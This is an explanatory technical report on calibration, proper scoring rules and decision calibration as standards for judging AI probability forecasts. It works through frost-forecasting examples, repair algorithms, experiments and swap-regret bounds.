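# Decision calibration as a standard for judging the probability forecasts AI systems give to people

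## Forecasts, calibration and scoring rules

A probability forecast is a stated probability that an event will happen, such as a 60% chance of rain tomorrow or a 12% chance that a patient returns to hospital within a month. People now get many such numbers from AI systems and have to make decisions with them. A clinician reads a risk score beside a patient's record, a grantmaker asks a language model how likely a project is to reach its goals, and someone planning a trip asks a chatbot whether a visa will arrive in time. Decision calibration is the standard that forecasts should be right on average within each group of cases in which the user would take the same action. It builds on two older tools, calibration and scoring rules, which meteorologists developed largely for forecasting rain. These tools apply to AI systems without change because, as *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition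 of Proper Scores* (2008) observes, it makes no difference to a score whether a human or a machine produced the probability.

*Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) takes its motivating example from Wisconsin's public schools. The state's Dropout Early Warning System uses eighth-grade test results to forecast the probability that each student will graduate on time. Officials use these forecasts to sort students into high, medium and low risk, and the category determines what help a student gets.

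### Calibration

A single forecast is hard to fault. If the forecast was 60% and the day stayed dry, nobody has yet shown a mistake. Over many days a check becomes possible. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, on 10% of the days with a 10% forecast, and so on for every value in use. Write p for the forecast, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The condition is then

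E[y | p] = p

or in words: among all cases with forecast p, the average outcome is p.

Calibration is a weaker requirement than it seems. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that one calibrated forecaster may put tomorrow's chance of rain at 60% and another at 30% without contradiction, because each percentage is an average over a different set of days. A forecaster who gives the long-run rate of rain every day is also calibrated, but tells people nothing beyond that rate.

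Real forecasters are never exactly calibrated, so one needs a measure of how far off they are. The usual one is the expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between the stated probability and the observed event rate:

ECE = E | E[y | p] − p |

Suppose a system forecasts a probability of 0.2 in half of all cases and 0.7 in the other half. The event happens in 30% of the first group and 60% of the second. Each forecast differs from the observed frequency by 0.1, so the expected calibration error is 0.1.

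Expected calibration error can change sharply when the forecasts barely change. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. The expected calibration error is about 0.5. Moving every forecast by a hundredth of a percentage point, to 50%, reduces it to zero. Gopalan and Hu count this against the measure, because a rounding difference should not decide whether a system passes. Hartline and colleagues see some sense in the jump, because a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would carry one on every dry day and go without on every wet one. Both views seem right, but for different users. Someone who takes an umbrella at a 20% chance of rain would take one under all three forecasts, so the fault would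 not affect them.

### Proper scoring rules

Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together. A scoring rule scores each forecast once the outcome is known, and the scores are then averaged. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the best-known rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He was responding to grading schemes that, he complained, tempted forecasters into "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. For yes-or-no events, the Brier score is now usually written as the average of (p − y)² over all cases, where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

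A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. That is the definition in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard reference. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If the event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

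q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain p, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when p = q.

A small change can make a proper scoring rule improper. One example is replacing the squared gap with the absolute gap |p − y|, which looks at least as natural. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected score becomes q + (1 − 2q)p. This is linear in p, so it is lowest at p = 0 or p = 1. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 therefore does best by stating 1.

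The proof treats q as fixed while p varies, so it assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) similarly assumes that the person who acts "cannot modify the environment". Both assumptions are safe for rain, but much less safe for a patient whose doctor reads the risk score and changes the treatment. If q moves with p, the two lines above no longer guarantee honesty.

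### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier score mixes several qualities, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them. Take N forecasts that use only a limited set of values. The value pₖ occurs nₖ times, the event happens in a share oₖ of those cases, and its rate over all cases is ō. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)²
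- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Reliability is like the expected calibration error, but it averages the squared gaps between forecasts and event rates instead of the absolute gaps. Despite its name, it is a penalty, so zero is best. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate cases with high event rates from cases with low ones. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so forecasters cannot change it.

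In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert derives the decomposition in a way that also makes its terms easier to understand. The derivation compares the original forecasts with two other sets for the same cases. The corrected set replaces each stated probability with the rate at which the event occurred when that probability was forecast, and the constant set always gives the overall event rate. Reliability is how much the correction improves the score. Resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the constant ones, and uncertainty is the constant forecasts' score. The original score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty because the other terms cancel, and the same method can split any other score.

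Brier's paper contains ten real rain forecasts that illustrate the three parts of the score. Brier added the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are halved here to match today's scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, which makes the uncertainty 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who gave 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21, with no reliability penalty and no resolution. Giving 0.2 every time would have scored 0.22, and the extra 0.01 is the squared distance from 0.2 to 0.3. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, so their resolution exceeded their reliability penalty by 0.115. Checking calibration alone would not have shown this. Brier warned that close agreement between forecast and observed probabilities does not show how useful the forecasts are.

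### From a forecast to an action

A decision task is a set of actions together with the payoff of each action under each outcome. Consider a fruit grower who gets a nightly frost forecast from an AI system and can cover the trees or leave them uncovered. Covering them costs 0.2 whatever the weather, while leaving them uncovered costs 1 if there is frost and nothing otherwise. The best response to a forecast is the action with the highest expected payoff if one takes the forecast as the true probability. If the forecast probability of frost is p, leaving the trees uncovered has an expected cost of p, so the grower should cover them whenever p is above the threshold of 0.2. With two actions of this kind, the threshold equals the cost of protection divided by the loss that protection avoids. Covering the trees does not change the weather, so the example is consistent with the assumption that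 forecasts do not affect the event.

Calibration makes it sensible for the grower to take the forecast at face value. If forecasts are calibrated, frost comes on a share v of the nights with forecast v, so the action that would be best if v were the true probability is also the best single action for those nights. Gopalan and Hu prove this for every decision task. They also prove the converse, that forecasts are calibrated if taking them at face value is the best possible use of them in every task. Simeone adds that this response is optimal only among rules that use nothing but the forecast, and that a calibrated forecast may carry very little information.

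That limit can cost the grower money. Suppose frost comes on 30% of nights. With a constant forecast of 0.3, the grower covers the trees every night and pays 0.2 a night. Another calibrated system forecasts 0.1 on half the nights and 0.5 on the other half. The grower then covers the trees only on the riskier nights, which costs an average of 0.1 a night over all nights. Leaving them uncovered on the other nights, when the chance of frost is 10%, adds an expected loss of 0.05. The average cost therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.15 a night. Both systems have a reliability term of zero, so the whole saving comes from resolution.

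### Every decision task is a scoring rule

Scoring a forecast is equivalent to evaluating the decisions it leads to. In any decision task, each forecast can be graded by the loss to a user who best responds to it, that is, who takes the action that would minimize expected loss if the forecast were correct. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that this grade is a proper score, meaning that forecasters cannot expect to gain by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. If the event has probability q, the best response to q minimizes the user's expected loss, so any other forecast leads to an action that is equally good or worse.

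Any proper score can also be turned into a decision problem in which the action is to choose a number and the payoff is that number's score. The best response to a forecast is then to choose the forecast. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) states the full equivalence, which it describes as well known and traces to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1971. Hartline and colleagues give the version for payoffs between 0 and 1.

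The grower's task yields a crude score, which is 0.2 if the forecast is above 0.2 and y otherwise. It is proper but not strictly proper, since forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 both lead the grower to cover the trees and so receive the same grade. Averaging such scores over many users gives the Brier score. If each grower in a crowd stands to lose 1, and their costs of covering are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those with costs below p cover their trees and pay p²/2 between them. The remaining share, 1 − p, pays y each. The total is ½(p − y)² + ½y, which is half the Brier score plus a term that the forecast cannot change. In Gneiting and Raftery's general form, the Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, while the logarithmic score, the other common choice, gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), and so gives much more weight to users who act on very small or very large probabilities.

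The Brier score averages over users with different decision thresholds, so a system with a better score can still be worse for a particular user. Suppose the probability of frost is 0.25 every night, and one system always forecasts 0.18 while another always forecasts 0.60. The first system has a much better Brier score, because its squared error against the true probability is about 0.005, compared with about 0.12 for the second. But the grower with a threshold of 0.2 would leave the trees uncovered under the first system, losing 0.25 a night on average, and cover them under the second, losing only 0.2.

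### Right for every number, or right for every action?

Full calibration is hard to check, which makes it difficult to demand even if it would protect every user. Many systems give a different number in nearly every case, so there are almost no repeated values to compare with outcomes. Analysts then group nearby forecasts into bins, and the result depends on the bins they choose. Gopalan and Hu report that in a close variant of the 50.01% example, the binned error swings between zero and almost one half depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even. More generally, Simeone explains that wide bins hide where the error lies, while narrow ones produce estimates with too much sampling noise. Events with more than two outcomes are even harder to check because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, and Derr and colleagues call reasonable guarantees for such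 events unrealistic.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, treats grouping cases by equal forecast as one choice among many, and partly a historical accident. In his broader definition, forecasts are calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur in it. The set could be all the nights on which the grower covers the trees. With 1,000 nights and 100 distinct forecast values, there are about ten nights per value, and an observed rate near one half has a standard error of roughly 0.16. Splitting the same nights evenly by the two actions reduces the standard error to about 0.02.

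Forecasts can fail a calibration test even when they are grouped more coarsely. Derr and colleagues report that the Wisconsin forecasts are miscalibrated both at individual values and on average within the three risk categories, although students in the high-risk category do graduate less often than the others. Coarser groups can also hide real faults. Suppose the forecaster who habitually says 50.01% or 49.99% now forecasts frost. The grower covers the trees every night, the average forecast is 50%, and frost comes on half the nights, so the average forecast exactly matches the frequency of frost within the only action taken. A neighbour who had worked out what the two numbers really meant would leave the trees uncovered on half the nights and save 0.1 a night. The grower takes the numbers at face value and so cannot make that saving. Is it enough for such a user that forecasts are right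 on average within each action?

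## What the standard requires and what it promises

A 2025 proof showed that if a user knows only that forecasts are right on average across the cases that lead to each action, the safest policy is to take them at face value. Zhao, Kim and colleagues had introduced this standard, decision calibration, in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021). They had a commercial problem in mind, in which a company sells many clinics a model that estimates the probability of each of several skin diseases from a photograph of a lesion. The clinics differ in the treatments they can offer and in how much harm a wrong decision does. The company doesn't know how much harm each mistake would do, and this changes when a clinic gets a new treatment. Full calibration would let every clinic trust the probabilities, but with several diseases it takes too much data to check. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked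 for something weaker, reasoning that a forecast error matters only if it could lead to a different decision.

### Equal predicted and actual losses

A loss function gives the loss from each action under each outcome, so it describes a decision task with payoffs counted as losses. For a user who best responds to forecasts, the predicted loss is the average loss the user would have if outcomes occurred with the forecast probabilities. It can be calculated before any outcome is known. The actual loss is the user's average loss under the outcomes that occur. Zhao and colleagues call forecasts decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if the predicted and actual losses are equal for every pairing of a loss function in the set with a best-response rule for any loss function in the set.

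This definition does not mention groups of cases, but for a yes-or-no event a short calculation brings them in. Let s(a) be the extra loss that the event causes when the user has taken action a, and let P(a) be the share of cases in which the user takes it. Then

actual loss − predicted loss = Σ P(a) · s(a) · (event rate − average forecast)

where the sum runs over the actions, and the event rate and average forecast are those of the cases in which the user takes action a. If the average forecast equals the event rate within each group of cases that share a best response, every term is zero and the losses agree whatever the costs are.

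The reverse holds only if the set of loss functions is rich enough. A single user's losses can agree despite nonzero gaps, because errors in two groups cancel or because the event doesn't affect the loss from some action. When the set contains every loss function with a given number of actions, one can choose losses that single out any one group, so every group's gap has to be zero. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) instead require a zero gap for each action of a named user, which they describe as a slight strengthening of the 2021 definition. This report uses their version when it refers to decision calibration for a particular user.

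### One record and two growers

Suppose a frost forecaster has issued 1,000 forecasts, using only three values.

| Forecast | Nights | Frosts predicted | Frosts observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 150 |

The forecasts of 0.3 are too low by 0.1 and those of 0.6 are too high by 0.1, so the forecaster is miscalibrated by the usual measure, with an expected calibration error of 0.06.

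The grower from the earlier example, whose covers cost 0.2 a night, would never notice it. This grower covers the trees on the 600 nights with a forecast of 0.3 or 0.6. The average forecast on those nights is 0.45, and frost comes on 270 of them, a frequency of 0.45. On the other 400 nights, the average forecast and the frequency of frost are both 0.1. The predicted and actual losses are both 160, made up of 120 for covering and 40 for frost damage.

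A second grower has more expensive covers, at 0.55 a night, and uses them only when the forecast is 0.6. Frost comes on half of those 300 nights, so the grower pays 165 for covers but would have lost only 150 by leaving the trees uncovered. On the remaining 700 nights the forecasts imply 130 frosts, but 160 occur. Over the whole record, the predicted loss is 295 and the actual loss is 325. The grower would have lost 310 by never covering the trees.

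The second grower's bill is 30 higher than predicted, and the whole excess comes from the uncovered nights. On the covered nights the bill is exactly as predicted, since covers cost 0.55 whether or not there is frost. But the grower wasted 15 on those nights by following the forecasts. Comparing only predicted and actual losses would miss this error, which is a good reason to check the gap for each action separately.

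### The two guarantees

Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration gives a user two guarantees, one of which is that the predicted loss is accurate. A hospital can therefore budget for its mistakes before it learns the outcomes, some of which it may never learn because it cannot follow up every patient.

The other guarantee is that best responding with one's own loss function does at least as well as using the best-response rule for any other loss function in the set. Under either rule, predicted loss equals actual loss. Best responding with one's own loss function minimizes predicted loss by definition, so its actual loss is no higher than the alternative rule's.

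The last step limits the guarantee because it requires the forecasts to be unbiased in the groups that the alternative rule creates, as well as in the user's own. A forecaster that is decision calibrated for a larger set of loss functions therefore protects each user against more alternative rules. Gopalan and Hu proved that full calibration protects against all of them. If the forecasts are known to be unbiased only within the user's own action groups, the guarantee covers replacing every use of one action with another. For instance, the first grower cannot gain by leaving the trees uncovered on all 600 nights. Later authors describe this guarantee as zero swap regret.

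Both guarantees are about averages. Zhao and colleagues caution against reading them as guarantees about individual decisions, which they consider usually impossible with machine learning alone. On a night with a forecast of 0.3, the first grower faces a 40% chance of frost, even though the grower's predicted and actual losses match on average. The definition also leaves out users who combine the forecast with other information. A doctor who sees both a risk score and the patient's age may treat two patients with the same score differently, and the scores could be too high for the old and too low for the young. Checking for such errors takes multicalibration, a stronger standard that requires calibration within many overlapping subgroups.

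The averages also depend on the mix of cases. Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, studies controllers that plan several steps ahead from forecasts of demand or disturbances, and points out that evidence of calibration for one mix may not hold when the frequency of each kind of situation changes. In the frost record, the first grower's forecasts are unbiased on covered nights only because forecasts of 0.3 and 0.6 are equally common and their errors cancel. Suppose next year has 450 nights with a forecast of 0.3 and 150 with a forecast of 0.6, while the forecaster and the frost rate for each forecast stay the same. The average forecast on covered nights then falls to 0.375, but frost comes on 42.5% of them. A fully calibrated forecaster would have stayed unbiased under this particular shift.

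### Older kinds of calibration as special cases

The 2021 definition is appealing in large part because it shows who benefits from the existing kinds of calibration. Zhao and colleagues prove that three of these kinds are each equivalent to decision calibration for some set of loss functions.

Confidence calibration, the most common test for image classifiers, covers only the class to which the model gives the highest probability. Among all cases in which that probability is 0.8, the model's top answer should be right 80% of the time. This is exactly what a user needs if they must either name the class or say "I don't know", and they lose 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount below 1 for declining to answer. It is much less useful to a clinic, because it does not test how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Suppose the model classifies two lesions as harmless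 moles, both with 80% confidence. If it gives the remaining 20% to melanoma in one case and to another harmless growth in the other, the right treatments probably differ.

Classwise calibration goes further and tests the probability of each disease separately. It covers users who care about one disease at a time and can answer yes, answer no or abstain, whatever losses they assign to the outcomes. It does not cover a clinic that gives the same treatment for either of two cancers, because the clinic acts on the sum of two probabilities. Even if each probability is right on average at every value it takes, the sum can be wrong among patients for whom the sum is high.

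Full calibration, which Zhao and colleagues call distribution calibration, is equivalent to decision calibration for all loss functions with any number of actions. It is so demanding partly because it covers users who choose among exponentially many actions, which real users seldom do. Zhao and colleagues therefore focus on all loss functions with at most a fixed number of actions K, and show that the number of cases needed to check or achieve decision calibration then grows only polynomially with K and the number of classes.

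For yes-or-no events, limiting the number of actions does not weaken the standard, because serving every user with two actions already requires full calibration. If forecasts are unbiased above every threshold, they must also be unbiased at each forecast value, since the cases with that value are the ones above one threshold but not the next. The standard is therefore weaker than full calibration only if it is limited to specified users.

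### Repairing a forecaster

Zhao and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes an existing forecaster and adjusts its forecasts until they are decision calibrated. It needs a set of cases with known outcomes, and it repeats these steps:

1. Among all the ways in which a user with K actions could divide the forecasts into best-response groups, find the division with the largest total gap between outcomes and forecasts, weighting each group by its share of cases.
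2. Within each group of that division, calculate the average outcome minus the average forecast.
3. Add this difference to every forecast in the group, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
4. Stop if no division has a total gap above a chosen tolerance. Otherwise start again with the new forecasts.

On the frost record, with two actions, the second grower's division is the worst in the first round. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.3 are too low by 0.043 on average, and forecasts of 0.6 are too high by 0.1, so the three values become 0.143, 0.343 and 0.5. The second grower now never covers the trees, and expects to lose 310 and does. But the change makes the forecasts worse for the first grower, who now expects 57 frosts on the 400 uncovered nights and gets 40. The first grower's division is therefore the worst in the second round, and correcting it gives forecasts of 0.1, 0.371 and 0.529.

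Both growers now have unbiased forecasts in every group. The forecasts are still not calibrated, because the true frost rates for the two highest forecast values are 0.4 and 0.5. If the algorithm only had to serve these two growers, it could stop here. But a third grower with a threshold of 0.45 would cover the trees on nights with a forecast of 0.529 and find frost slightly less often than forecast, so an algorithm that must serve everyone would continue.

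Fixing one user's forecasts can harm another's, but the process still ends because every round brings the forecasts closer to the outcomes. Shifting a group's forecasts by their average error reduces the group's mean squared error by the square of that shift. In the example, the reliability term of the Brier score drops from 0.006 to 0.0017 and then to 0.0005. The number of rounds is limited because squared error cannot fall below zero, and correcting a division whose gap exceeds the tolerance reduces it by at least some minimum amount. For a tolerance of ε, Zhao and colleagues prove a limit proportional to K/ε². By the same argument, the repair does not make the forecasts less accurate on the data used to fit them, and with enough data this nearly holds for new cases too.

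Searching for the worst division is the hard step when there are many classes. Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp boundaries between groups with gradual ones, so that each forecast belongs partly to several groups and a standard optimizer can improve the boundaries in small steps. Forecasts that pass the test with gradual boundaries also pass it with sharp ones. Zhao and colleagues do not prove that the search is fast, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient in general.

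### The first experiments

Zhao and colleagues first tested their algorithm on the skin-lesion example. They trained an image-recognition network on HAM10000, a public collection of images in seven diagnostic categories, and it reached about 90% accuracy. They set aside roughly 15% of the images for recalibration and 10% for the final test. For every method, they began with temperature scaling, a simple correction that makes every probability more or less extreme by the same factor. They then applied either their own algorithm or Dirichlet calibration, an established method that adjusts the probabilities of all the classes together.

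In one illustration, a hospital decides whether to treat a lesion, with a high loss for leaving a malignant lesion untreated and a moderate loss for treating a benign one. The hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than its predicted loss before decision recalibration, but the two nearly matched afterwards. To cover a wider range of users, Zhao and colleagues also drew 500 random loss functions, each with three actions. Their algorithm reduced the average and worst gaps between predicted and actual loss by more than Dirichlet calibration did. Accuracy also rose by 0.4%.

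The decisions themselves improved only slightly. The hospital mainly gained an accurate estimate of its losses, which is useful but a smaller benefit than the phrase "calibrating predictions to decisions" might suggest. The experiment also provides little evidence about how doctors would behave, because its simulated users always chose the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast, and most of the losses assigned to their decisions were randomly generated.

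In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using networks that other researchers had already tuned for it. They used 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing, and varied the number of categories from 10 to 1,000. The gap between predicted and actual loss shrank in every case, though less with 1,000 categories, where the algorithm needed more rounds and tended to overfit. Dirichlet calibration worked with 10 categories but deteriorated much faster than their method as the number grew. Accuracy again rose, by 0.3% on average. In a further test, they recalibrated on clean images and evaluated on deliberately corrupted ones, and both the decisions and the loss estimates still improved.

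More recent evidence casts doubt on whether tailoring the correction to decisions is always worthwhile. Preciado trained a forecaster for a simulated controller and compared a correction built around the controller's decisions with a generic correction of the same complexity. The decision-based correction reduced expected cost by 2.6% and the generic one by 3.2%, and the generic one did better in all 200 repetitions. The study used synthetic data and only one kind of controller, so it does not overturn the results on images. But it suggests treating decision calibration mainly as a standard for judging forecasts, and leaving open which method is best for meeting it.

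### Forecasts of quantities

Some decisions depend on a quantity, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. A forecaster can then state a distribution, with a probability for every possible length of stay. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues adapted decision calibration to this case in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (2021). Their users choose between two actions and care whether the quantity falls above or below some cutoff. For example, a hospital might book a new patient into a bed if the present occupant is likely enough to leave within three days.

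The usual test for such forecasts is average calibration. Across all patients, the actual stay should fall below the forecast's median half of the time, below its tenth percentile 10% of the time, and so on for every percentile. Forecasts can pass this test even if stays run longer than forecast for patients with short forecasts and shorter than forecast for patients with long ones, because the errors can cancel. But the hospital books new patients only into the beds of patients with short forecasts, so it will be overbooked.

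Threshold calibration requires the percentiles to be right within each of the user's two groups. For every cutoff and every probability level, the patients whose forecast probability of a stay below the cutoff is no higher than that level must pass the average-calibration test on their own. Sahoo and colleagues show that the remaining patients then pass it too. They also prove that predicted and actual losses agree for all users of this type if and only if the forecasts are threshold calibrated. This is because a user's loss is a weighted sum of two error rates, for acting when one should not have and for failing to act when one should have, and threshold calibration makes the forecaster's estimates of both rates correct.

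Their algorithm resembles the one for classes. It finds the cutoff and probability level with the largest error, splits the cases there, recalibrates each side separately and repeats. Sahoo and colleagues tested it on hospital stays from the intensive-care database MIMIC-III, household wealth estimated from satellite images, and several standard benchmarks. They simulated users with 50 cutoffs and 50 ratios between the losses from the two kinds of error. Threshold calibration reduced the gap between predicted and actual loss more than any alternative. Average calibration did not reliably help, and on a protein benchmark it widened the gap at some cutoffs.

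In one case, where the forecaster could produce distributions with more complicated shapes, enforcing full calibration increased both the gap and the users' losses compared with leaving the forecasts alone. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that the data contained too few cases with similar forecasts, so the corrections did not carry over to new cases. A stronger standard can leave users worse off if there is not enough data to meet it.

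As with the skin lesions, the decisions were about as good as before. Sahoo and colleagues warn that estimating one's losses accurately does not make one's decisions optimal, since a forecaster that gives everyone the same overall distribution also passes. Their results also depend on the assumption that forecasts do not affect the outcome.

### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

There may still be a better way to use the forecasts. In the earlier example with forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99%, a neighbour who had decoded the two numbers saved money that the grower could not. Kiyani and colleagues ask what a cautious user should do without such inside knowledge. Their user knows the forecasts and which calibration tests they pass, and considers every set of true event rates consistent with both. The user then chooses the rule for turning forecasts into actions that has the highest expected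 payoff in the worst of these cases. Such a rule is called minimax optimal.

If the forecasts are fully calibrated, only one set of event rates is possible, and the user should best respond to the forecasts. If nothing is known about the forecasts, the user should ignore them and always take the safest action. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the user should switch from caution to best responding all at once, as soon as the forecasts are decision calibrated for that user. Best responding is then minimax optimal, and it remains so if the forecasts pass further tests.

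Best responding earns the same average payoff under every possible set of event rates, because within each action group only the average rate matters, and that average is known. If the forecasts are exactly right, no other rule does better than best responding. Since that is one of the possibilities, no other rule's worst case can be better than the payoff that best responding guarantees.

The first grower knows only that frost comes on 45% of the covered nights. Frost might never come when the forecast is 0.3 and come on 90% of nights when it is 0.6. Leaving the trees uncovered at 0.3 would then save 60. But the rates could equally be reversed, and the same policy would cause 270 in frost damage to save 60 in covers. Covering the trees on all 600 nights costs 120 in either case. The neighbour's advantage comes from information that the guarantee does not include.

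The result supports the standard more strongly than the 2021 guarantees did, because it compares best responding with every rule based on the forecasts. It also applies to several users at once, provided the forecasts are unbiased within each user's action groups. It assumes that users want the highest expected payoff and choose from a limited number of actions. The first assumption fails for a farmer who would go bankrupt after one bad night, unless the payoffs already reflect the bankruptcy.

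Real forecasts will miss the standard, but small misses do limited harm. Kiyani and colleagues show that the worst-case payoff from best responding is within m × L × ε of the best worst-case payoff any rule can achieve. Here m is the number of actions, L measures how strongly the payoff depends on the outcome, and ε is the largest product of an action group's gap and its share of cases. For either grower, m is 2 and L is 1, so an ε of 0.01 weakens the guarantee by at most 0.02 a night.

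If the forecasts are further off than that, the user should stop taking them at face value. In general, the user should work out the least favourable event rates that the known tests allow and choose the best action for those rates. When the forecasts are known to be unbiased within certain ranges, or bins, this simply means treating every forecast in a bin as if it were the bin's average.

Suppose the second grower applies this to the frost record, knowing only that forecasts are unbiased both below 0.2 and above it. The average forecasts in these two ranges are 0.1 and 0.45. Both are below the grower's threshold of 0.55, so the grower should never cover the trees, and loses 310 instead of 325. A grower with a threshold of 0.35 should cover them at forecasts of 0.3 as well as 0.6, which reduces the loss from 265 to 250. This caution increases the loss if the forecasts were right all along.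 If frost had come on 60% of the nights with a forecast of 0.6, the second grower would have lost 180 on those nights by not covering the trees, compared with 165 by covering them.

Kiyani and colleagues measured how much a user loses by following the cautious rule on two real datasets, daily bike rentals and California house values. The user chose among three levels of staffing for the bikes, or of investment for the houses. The forecaster was a small neural network trained to minimize squared error, which leads to a weak form of calibration in which errors average out to zero when weighted by the forecast. The cautious rule relied on that property alone. On ordinary test data it earned 0.463 for the bikes, compared with 0.474 for best responding, and 0.207 compared with 0.216 for the houses. Kiyani and colleagues then made the outcomes as bad as possible for a user who best responds, while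 preserving the weak calibration. Under those outcomes the cautious rule earned more than best responding, with 0.412 compared with 0.393 for the bikes and 0.166 compared with 0.155 for the houses.

These constructed worst cases show how much could go wrong more than how much usually does. On the ordinary data, a user who trusted forecasts with no guarantee of decision calibration did slightly better than one who hedged. Hedging makes most sense for someone who has reason to think future cases will differ from past ones, or who could not tolerate the worst case. A user with a good record of past forecasts and outcomes can take the simpler option of replacing each forecast with the rate at which the event has followed it.

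## Choosing which users the standard must cover

Two people with almost identical payoffs can fare very differently with the same forecasts. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, give an example that resembles the forecaster who said 50.01% on dry days and 49.99% on wet ones. The forecast is, say, 51% whenever the event will not happen and 49% whenever it will, with each used half the time. These forecasts are decision calibrated for a user who acts at 49% or above, and so always acts. Another user acts only at 50% or above, and so acts exactly when the event will not happen. For the same action and outcome, the two users' payoffs never differ by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the second user earns 0 every time, and would have earned 1 by doing the opposite.

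The frost forecasts were a milder example of this, unbiased for one grower and biased for the other. Calling a system decision calibrated therefore means little without saying for which users. An evaluator can choose to cover one known decision task, a list of tasks, or every possible task.

### One known decision task

When the evaluator knows the decision, the natural question is whether the user lost anything by following the forecasts. Swap regret measures this. Take all the cases in which the user chose a particular action, and find the single action that would have earned the most in those same cases. Do this for every action, add up the gains and divide by the total number of cases. In symbols,

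swap regret = max (1/T) Σ [v(φ(aₜ), yₜ) − v(aₜ, yₜ)]

where T is the number of cases, aₜ is the user's action in case t, yₜ is the outcome, and v(a, y) is the payoff of action a under outcome y. The maximum runs over every rule φ that gives each action a replacement, which may be the action itself. External regret is a weaker measure, which compares the user's choices only with taking one fixed action throughout.

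Forecasts that are unbiased within each best-response group leave the user almost no swap regret. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues proved this for forecasts made in sequence (*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, 2023), and Tang, Fang and colleagues proved it for cases drawn at random from a population (*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, 2025).

The proof takes only a few lines. For a given action a, let P be the share of cases in which the user takes it, and let p̄ and ȳ be the average forecast and the event rate in those cases. Suppose that P × |ȳ − p̄| is at most ε for every action, and that no action's payoff changes by more than L when the outcome changes from 0 to 1. Write v(a, q) for the expected payoff of action a if the event has probability q. Then for any other action b:

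1. P × v(b, ȳ) ≤ P × v(b, p̄) + Lε, because the bias in the group is small.
2. v(b, p̄) ≤ v(a, p̄), because a looked at least as good as b at every forecast in the group, and so also at their average.
3. P × v(a, p̄) ≤ P × v(a, ȳ) + Lε, again because the bias is small.

Replacing a with b therefore gains at most 2Lε. If |A| is the number of actions, adding up the gains gives

swap regret ≤ 2L|A|ε.

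For the second grower in the frost record, L is 1, |A| is 2 and ε is 0.03, so the bound is 0.12 a night, while the actual swap regret is 0.015. The bound is loose because it covers the worst case, in which the bias distorts the payoffs of both actions as much as possible, and leaves out the margin by which the chosen action looked better.

The first and third steps replace the average payoff in a group with the payoff at the average outcome. This is valid only if payoffs are linear in the outcome. They always are for a yes-or-no event, because two points determine a line, but they may not be for a quantity. Suppose a system forecasts a hospital stay of 3 days for every patient, and half of them leave after 1 day and half after 5. The forecasts are right on average. A hospital that trusts them promises each bed to a new patient on day 4, and loses 1 whenever the old patient is still there.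 It loses 0.5 per bed on average, but would have lost only 0.4 by keeping the bed free.

The hospital could avoid this by asking for a probability for each length of stay, since expected payoffs are always linear in probabilities. Another solution, used in the 2025 paper *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, is to apply the requirement to estimates of the user's loss instead of forecasts of the outcome.

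The proof also uses the outcomes that occurred when the user took action a to evaluate action b. That is reasonable for frost, because the grower's actions don't affect whether it occurs. But suppose a doctor treats every patient with a high risk score, and most of them recover. The calculation would assume that the same patients would have recovered without treatment, so the doctor's swap regret would no longer measure what the doctor could have gained.

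### A listed set of tasks

An evaluator with several tasks in mind can apply the same test to each. Twenty users with three actions each require 60 averages. If the forecasts pass for the whole list, a user can gain at most 2L|A|ε by acting as if they had another listed user's payoffs, even if they then swap the resulting actions for others. Zhao and colleagues had proved this protection for exact decision calibration, and Tang and colleagues show that it extends to forecasts with small errors.

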